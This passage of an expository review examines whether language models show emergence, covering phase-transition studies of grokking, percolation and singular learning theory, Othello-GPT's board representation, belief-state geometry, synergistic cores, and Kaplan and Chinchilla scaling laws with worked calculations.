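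One score can also depend on several internal changes. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on labelled sequences of numbers that interrupted one another. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume the matching sequence. It learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier in training than to produce the first entry after the label, and the two skills used separate circuits. They found a similar gap on a translation task in checkpoints of OLMo, a public language model. A test that credits only complete answers would show no progress until the model learned the later skill.

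### Percolation as a theory of thresholds

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) calls an ability emergent only when performance on several tasks improves nonlinearly at the same time and the model, at that point, learns a structure in the data that helps with all of them. This definition is closer to the physicists' usage than Wei and colleagues' is, but it still does not require a large-scale description that predicts the model's behaviour.

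The test used an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A sentence could combine an entity only with properties that suited it, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words. Much later, it began to accept valid pairs of entities and descriptions that it had never seen together. The account of grokking is unlikely to explain these changes, because it begins with memorising a fixed training set and this model received fresh sentences at every step.

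Lubana and colleagues explain the last change with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into large clusters. Each training sentence that combines an entity with a property links the two. At first, these links form only small, separate clusters. With E entities and K properties, a large cluster begins to form at about √(E × K) random links. For one class in this language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. A model could then use the chain of links between an entity and a property to infer that they form a valid pair, even if it has never seen them together.

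The theory predicts that four times as many properties should double the training needed to reach the threshold. This held when Lubana and colleagues tested whether the model matched descriptions to entities correctly. But for unscrambling, the training needed grew with the number of properties, K, to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would multiply it by eight. They have no explanation for this. The theory also predicts a bend rather than a vertical jump, because the large cluster starts from almost nothing and grows steadily past the threshold.

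*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies similar mathematics to model size. The points are now skills, and larger models have more links between skills. A model can do a task if the largest cluster contains all the skills the task needs. With an average of 1.5 links per skill, that cluster contains 58% of the skills, and with 3 links it contains 94%. The chance that it contains all five of a randomly chosen set of skills rises from 7% to 74%. Much of this rise comes from requiring all five, just as exact-match scoring requires every token to be right. The paper assumes that these skills and links exist and does not measure them in a neural network.

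### Singular learning theory

Many different parameter settings give a network the same loss. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies how freely the parameters can change around a solution without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. The volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a low λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well and the solution is, in effect, simpler.

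The theory is about Bayesian inference, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it fits the data. After n examples, the solution with the lowest free energy dominates:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the solution's average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The simple solution dominates up to about 42,600 examples, and the complex one dominates after that. Around this point, adding 1,000 examples changes the odds from about 90 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to about 90 to 1 in favor of the complex one. A smooth trade-off between accuracy and simplicity can therefore cause an abrupt switch.

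Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of their two-layer model and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages. Four of these stages coincided with changes they could identify, including the two steps in building the induction circuit. Researchers can estimate λ without knowing in advance what the network will learn, unlike the measures for modular addition.

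The word "Drives" in Hoogland and colleagues' title is stronger than their evidence, which does not show that changes in λ cause changes in structure. The Bayesian theory weighs all possible parameter settings, whereas real training follows a single path through them, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the theory as an analogy. λ also fell during one stage in which the induction circuit was forming, whereas the theory usually describes switches from lower to higher λ.

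### Are these phase transitions?

Calling a jump a phase transition implies more than a steep curve. There should be a control parameter, such as the temperature of a piece of iron, and an order parameter, such as its magnetisation. The change should also get sharper as the system gets larger. A small magnet loses its magnetisation over a range of temperatures, and this range narrows as the number of atoms grows. In a smooth crossover, the change stays gradual however large the system is.

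Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested all three conditions on modular addition. Their control parameter was the share of possible sums in the training set. Their system size was the modulus p, which they varied from 53 to 397. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in its five main directions of variation. They trained 50 models for each combination of p and training share.

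As p grew, the order parameter rose more steeply, and the rise stayed close to a training share of 40%. The differences between runs near this threshold also kept growing with p. In a smooth crossover they should level off, but a statistical comparison strongly favoured continued growth. Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the order parameter jumps or rises continuously in the limit of large p.

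This is good evidence for a transition in one small transformer design, but the modulus p varied less than tenfold, and the comparison used only one simple formula for a crossover. The modulus also measures the size of the problem, while the network stayed the same size. Bi and colleagues chose the modulus as their measure of size because they think changing a network's width, depth or number of parameters produces a different kind of system rather than a larger version of the same one.

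Other researchers have used different order parameters for grokking. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the sum of the squared parameters and finds that its fluctuations peak at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test accuracy rises fastest later, at epoch 145. Unlike magnetisation, this sum is above zero on both sides of the transition. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how bursts of change spread through networks of different sizes, and finds a gradual rise through the jump in accuracy. Researchers do not yet agree on which quantity shows the network becoming ordered.

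The comparison with phase transitions is weaker for language models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an abrupt change from fragments to coherent words in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. They studied only one model size, so they could not test whether the change sharpens as models get larger.

A more basic problem with Wei and colleagues' graphs is that test scores are a poor order parameter, because they do not measure internal organisation, and that scale has to serve as both the control parameter and the size of the system. A physicist can change a magnet's temperature without changing its number of atoms, then repeat the experiment on a larger magnet. Researchers could do something similar with language models by varying the mixture of training data at several model sizes, with many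 seeds for each combination, and checking whether an internal measure changes more sharply in larger models. Zhao and colleagues varied both data and size but tracked scores and losses rather than internal structure.

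## Whether language models show emergence in the complexity-science sense

Krakauer and colleagues judge the published claims about language models by whether there are macro variables that predict what a model does. They find the evidence incomplete in every case, but most suggestive in research on models' internal representations. Even a confirmed phase transition would not by itself provide such variables.

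### Five conditions

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold. The first is scaling, in which a new organisation arises because the system gains more components of the same kind. The second is criticality, in which a new organisation arises because the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition. In both cases, the new organisation must permit a new description of the system. The third is compression, which means that the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently. The fourth is a novel basis, a small set of internal elements that the system can combine to encode a large body of data. The fifth is generalisation, which means that what the system acquired on one task also works on different ones.

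Krakauer and colleagues apply these conditions to double descent, in which a network's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They disagree with researchers who have proposed this as a case of emergence, because ordinary polynomial regression can produce the same pattern. They are more impressed by work that Guth and Ménard were preparing in 2025 on a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images. The error peaked just as the statistics of the network's weights changed from an exponential pattern to a scale-free one. They count this as emergence because an internal reorganisation accompanied the better performance.

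The list is loose because it does not specify how many conditions are enough, and almost any successful learner generalises to some extent. Their account is stricter in requiring, at minimum, a coarse-graining that predicts.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, such as a gas or a crystal, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. A knowledge-in system, such as an organism, an economy or a language model, takes in structure from a complex environment.

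Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. Researchers can describe both the local mechanism and the global property of a flock, but a language model's test scores show them only the global property.

A system can also succeed suddenly without any new large-scale organisation. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer writes the last loop, then work perfectly. A trained network could likewise match the regularities in its data one by one and never form a reduced model of them. Krakauer and colleagues think this possibility matters more if text already contains a nearly complete description of the world, or works as a kind of programming language for the network, but they say that nobody has established either.

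Krakauer and colleagues are right that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a language model shows emergence. But the model's origin cannot settle it either, because closure depends on whether macro variables predict their own future, not on how the system came to have them. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems must screen off irrelevant microscopic detail. Whether a system is knowledge-in or knowledge-out affects how surprising a reduced description is, but not whether one exists.

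Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that neural networks are emergent in the same way as other complex nonlinear systems, and that the disputes over metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss this. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but the ability to recognise a cat is spread over the whole network. Nonlinearity is essential, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer. It also makes training extremely sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all of them afresh.

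This is a good argument that nobody can work out a network's abilities by inspecting its neurons, a property close to Bedau's weak emergence, but the argument does not provide macro variables. An untrained network is just as nonlinear as a trained one, so nonlinearity can't explain why only the trained network has the ability. The experiment with starting weights concerns which network training produces, and gives little evidence about whether the finished network has a simpler description.

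In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025), Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer would also start with behaviour, though for a different purpose. They complain that benchmarks measure how well models do tasks, not what the models do to complete them. They want researchers to sort behaviour into categories that explain performance across many tasks, then use those categories to guide the study of mechanisms. Copying from earlier text might be one such category. This is compatible with Krakauer and colleagues' position. A catalogue of behaviours would not demonstrate emergence, but it would specify what a reduced description has to predict, which researchers need to know before they look for one.

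### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known candidate for a reduced description is the board in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or any information about the board's layout.

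Li and colleagues' main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation does not explain this, because another model had an error rate of only 0.02% even though its training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

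To look for the board, they used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. At the best layer, a probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, never had an error rate below 20%.

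The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes identified the contents of squares with up to 99.6% accuracy.

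A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then counted the errors in the model's top predictions, judged against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer.

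Othello-GPT therefore has a reduced description. Many sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal. Someone who knew only those two things could predict almost perfectly which moves the model treats as legal. The coarse-graining is also fairly simple. A linear probe for the whole board has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights, while the model has about 25 million parameters.

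The edits show that the model uses the board, at least in part. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, which seems too harsh, especially given the results on unreachable positions. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. Edits to the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably has more than one way of finding legal moves. None of these experiments directly tests closure, which would require checking whether the other activations help to predict the model's output once one knows the board.

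### One algorithm or many small rules

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that the internal model is as compact as it first appeared. They cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report in which Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably works out the board and the legal moves by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

Under one rule, when a player places a disc on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. In three of the layers, such neurons detected about 75% of the 1,036 relevant patterns very accurately. Disabling one in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points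 on average and barely affected other squares. Disabling one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 points.

Messy rules are compatible with emergence. The collisions of water molecules are messy too, and fluid dynamics works because it can leave them out. The findings do count against a stronger claim, that the network found a short general procedure for playing Othello. Rules tied to particular squares would not carry over to a larger board, so they are poor evidence of generalisation.

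Even the stronger claim has not been refuted. Lin and colleagues say they cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. One commenter on their report pointed out that a short program for checking moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once. On this view, the test is whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules. The network's design also limits how it can track the board. The obvious method is to update the board after each of up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for all its computation.

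### Belief states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, whereas text usually leaves its reader uncertain about the situation behind it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can predict best by tracking a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

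One of their examples repeats a cycle of three bits: a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the observer sees 01, the next bit must be the random one. If the observer sees 10, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit is therefore a fair coin toss after both 01 and 10, but the bit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01 and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if the observer saw 10. An observer who kept only the forecast for the next bit could not tell these two cases apart.

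Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a network trained only to predict the next token would also represent distinctions that matter for predicting later tokens. They trained small four-layer transformers on two other sources. The first had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 final activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the same procedure produced only a blob at the centre of the triangle. The fractal formed gradually during training, so such structure can develop without a jump.

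In the second source, every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two random bits before it. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full set of belief states, but all the layers together did.

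A belief state summarizes a source's past output and predicts its future output as well as the whole history does. The belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of the source's epsilon-machine. This correspondence is a property of the source, and it applies to the network only if the network uses the belief state to make its predictions, which Shai and colleagues did not test.

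In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on six public language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Without further training, they gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states well, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

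They then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' next-letter predictions shifted to match the new belief, most reliably when the edit was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not produce the same shift. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes similar edits in a transformer that represents several interacting agents, changing the belief about one agent at a time. It concludes that the network had learned how beliefs relate to next-token probabilities and had not just memorised cases.

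This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary language models use a reduced description of the kind complexity scientists have in mind, but it has gaps. A belief state includes the forecast for the next token, so the edits might work only by changing that forecast. When Balcells and colleagues changed the belief without changing the forecast, the change showed up in later layers, but the researchers could not tell whether it affected predictions further ahead. The main model's outputs were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses just the last three to five letters, so the model does not seem to make full use of the information.

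The right variables also aren't always straight directions in a network's activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models' beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on a curved surface. Moving the activations in a straight line can change something the researcher meant to leave alone, and edits that follow the surface work better.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can calculate the correct belief states for the writing on the internet. The researchers could do so in all these experiments because they knew the source of the data. Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state for realistic data to have more dimensions than the network has room for. A language model would then have to compress it, and they leave open what information it would keep.

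### The synergistic core

Researchers can also look for large-scale organisation without knowing in advance what a model should represent. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads as the parts of each model, except in one model, where they used its "experts", sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens. They recorded the overall size of each part's output over 100 tokens while the models answered prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. For each pair of parts, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next.

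In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, synergy predominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late layers. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare them to the regions of the human brain that combine information from many sources.

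The models' outputs changed more when the researchers disabled the most synergistic parts first than when they disabled parts in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to a random selection, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least. The researchers also trained half the heads of a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model improved most when they trained the more synergistic half. When they fine-tuned it on example solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

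Riedl and Rosas take the ablations as evidence that tasks that combine information need the core. The ablations show that these heads matter, but synergy may not be the reason. Removing a redundant head should do little harm, because other heads carry the same information. Removing a head with unique information would do more harm, even if it did not interact with any other head. The measure may also count unique information as synergy, because it uses the minimum rule for redundancy. It covers only pairs of parts, and the size of a head's output reveals little about its content.

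The core indicates where parts of the model may be working together, but it is not yet a reduced description because it provides no macro variable and no rule for predicting what the model will do next. It is therefore some evidence of emergence if emergence is defined by synergy, but it provides nothing to test under definitions that require closure. The Othello board, by contrast, is a clear macro variable, and it was found without a synergy score.

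### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A network has an emergent capability if it performs a task using new coarse-grained variables inside it. Emergent intelligence means using such variables to solve a wide range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less", and think language models show emergent capability at best.

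Part of their case is that language models use a lot of energy and that their internal workings look far from economical. They cite researchers at Anthropic, who found that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully required an enormous causal graph even in fairly simple contexts. They also point to how people learn from instruction. In one experiment, humans and monkeys learned associations between symbols by trial and error, and their brains came to represent the hidden context behind them. A human who received a verbal explanation formed the same representation within minutes.

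Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had shown this in a language model. Experiments by Balcells and colleagues come fairly close, since the models formed a new internal structure from a prompt alone, without any change to their parameters. But the models needed thousands of examples rather than a sentence of explanation.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this test of intelligence. In a well-known experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army among several roads. Only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant.

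Expertise is often just as narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that experts mostly accumulate patterns, which is doing "more with more". If that counts as intelligence in people, a machine made of millions of specialised modules should count as intelligent too.

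This is a strong objection to making compression a requirement for intelligence, but it is weaker as a claim about what people can do. In another version of the tumour experiment, everyone solved the problem once they were told to use the story, which supports Krakauer and colleagues' point about the power of a short instruction. Kilov also accepts that the inverse-square law is a real, though rare, case of emergent intelligence. The objection does not help settle the question of emergence, because a collection of specialised modules may or may not have a reduced description.

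Research mathematics suits the "more with less" criterion because Krakauer and colleagues use the gifted mathematician as their model of intelligence. They expect language models to be most useful on problems that require brute force. A language model's proof counts against that expectation if it is short and carries an idea from one field into another, but not if it is a long search through cases. Researchers can't tell from a finished proof, however, how much computation went into finding it or whether the model could use the idea again. They could test for reuse by giving the model a second problem that can be solved with the same idea and measuring how much less computation it needs.

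## Scaling laws as large-scale regularities

Unlike the board in Othello-GPT, which summarises part of what happens inside one model, a scaling law leaves out the inside of models. It lets a researcher estimate a model's pre-training loss before training, from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, without knowing the value of any parameter. To decide whether this is emergence in the complexity-science sense, we need to know how researchers obtain such a law, how far it holds and why.

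### Fitting the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant. This relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent is the line's downward slope. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The corresponding exponents were 0.095 for training data and 0.050 for computation. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

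Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more computation to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if the run had been planned to end there. This made training on less text seem less effective than it was.

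Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with N and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The researchers used a computer search to find the five constants that best matched the predicted losses to the measured ones, while limiting the influence of outliers. Because such a search can get stuck on a poor answer, they ran it from 4,500 starting combinations and kept the best result. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

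Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training Gopher took a similar amount of computation to training Chinchilla (roughly 6ND floating-point operations), but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher in practice, by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally, so each should rise roughly 3.2-fold when computation rises tenfold.

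Their rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than this rule gives, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### How firm the constants are

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs. Their own fit was:

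L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original search stopped too early because of how it combined errors. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even less accurate, adding about 13% to the data term for a typical run. The original fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla.

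For Chinchilla, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, less than 2% above the old figure. But the supposedly unavoidable part of the loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and the part due to limited training falls by more than half, from 0.163 to 0.075. A formula can therefore predict the total loss well even if its terms don't measure what their names suggest.

The constants also vary with the data and the type of model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web text. It assumed the two exponents were equal and obtained 0.353 for both, with an E of about 1.87. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over several rounds, have similar exponents to ordinary ones, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more data for them than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule does. The general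 advice is more robust than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that this is because the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the compute budget grows if α and β are nearly equal.

Extrapolation is a harder test than fitting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula predicts large runs poorly from small ones, and does worse as the gap in computation widens. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas and, in one comparison, cuts the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that their smallest, middle and largest runs implied slightly different slopes. The power law is thus an approximation that works over a limited range.

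### The dimension of the data

Why should the loss follow a power law at all? Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, picture the training examples as points scattered over a smooth surface with d dimensions. A network does well on a new example if it has seen a similar one, so its error depends on the distance to the nearest training point. Halving that distance takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. They argue that the error falls at least as fast as the fourth power of the distance if the network approximates the surface well with flat pieces. This gives:

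loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

If this held exactly for language, Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095 would imply about 42 dimensions. Models would improve slowly with more data because text can vary in so many independent ways. The same argument applies to parameters, since a larger network can divide the surface into smaller pieces.

This applies to whichever of data and parameters is in short supply. As the plentiful one increases, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, because only random variation remains and it averages out. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that a single system shows both kinds of scaling, one for each quantity. Developers can use the exponents to find a bottleneck. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and takes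 this as a sign that its chemistry models were short of good data.

In artificial tasks where Bahri and colleagues set the dimension d themselves, the measured exponents matched 4/d. The match was less clear on standard image datasets. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for text, where adding "not" can reverse what text should come next.

### Many sudden skills and one smooth curve

The geometric theory does not account for sudden abilities. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain both these abilities and the smooth loss curve. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and the frequencies follow a power law.

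A small case shows how this works. Suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that skill number k is the one needed for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens. Half of all tokens then need skill 1, a sixth need skill 2 and a twelfth need skill 3. A token costs one unit of avoidable loss if the model lacks the skill and nothing if it has it. The first n skills cover n/(n + 1) of the tokens, so the average avoidable loss is 1/(n + 1). If every skill takes up a million parameters, the results are:

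| Parameters | Skills learned | Average avoidable loss | Avoidable loss on tokens that need skill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99 million | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 999 million | 999 | 0.001 | 0 |

Each roughly tenfold increase in size cuts the average loss tenfold, as a power law requires. But between 99 million and 100 million parameters, the model goes from complete failure to complete success on skill 100, while the average loss falls by only 0.0001. Anyone who watched only the average would miss the change. A benchmark whose questions all need skill 100 would show a jump even if its score were continuous. If the questions needed skills spread from 1 to 1,000, the score would climb gradually.

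More generally, frequencies proportional to k^(−(α + 1)) give an avoidable loss proportional to n^(−α). In the example, α = 1, so the loss falls far faster than it does in real models. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by only about 17%.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each requiring the parity of a different set of 3 bits out of 100. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows that sudden learning can produce a smooth curve if the data have the right structure.

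The evidence that ordinary text has this structure is weaker. The Pythia models' loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on many skills. That would explain the pattern, but so would gradual learning. Some of the sharp drops may also have been luck, since there was only one training run per size. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, and found recognisable skills such as continuing a number sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicts 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but not a strong test of it.

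The measured exponents fit the quantisation model less well. If a language model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1), which is always below the parameter exponent α. Besiroglu and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.348 would then imply a data exponent of 0.258, but they found 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal.

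The quantisation model shows that a smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden abilities, so neither is evidence against the other. The model assumes that most of what language models learn comes in discrete pieces, which is still an open question. Michaud and colleagues call this probably their riskiest assumption.

### Predicting an exponent from text

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues had to fit their exponents to training runs. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two properties of the text.

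The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they find to be roughly as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) In a training set of P tokens, chance coincidences produce noise of about P^(−1/2), and a model can't learn from a link weaker than the noise. The two are equal at a distance of P^(1/(2β)), so this is how far back a model can usefully look. The second property is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as one sees more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ). Putting the useful distance into this expression gives:

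avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Doubling the useful distance therefore takes about 3.4 times as much text, and the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. When they trained transformers from scratch on each dataset, the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

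This is a much stricter test than fitting a curve, but it has two limits. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. This makes the prediction depend partly on the networks and not only on the text, though several network designs gave nearly the same value. Their experiments also covered useful distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models can take in more than 100,000.

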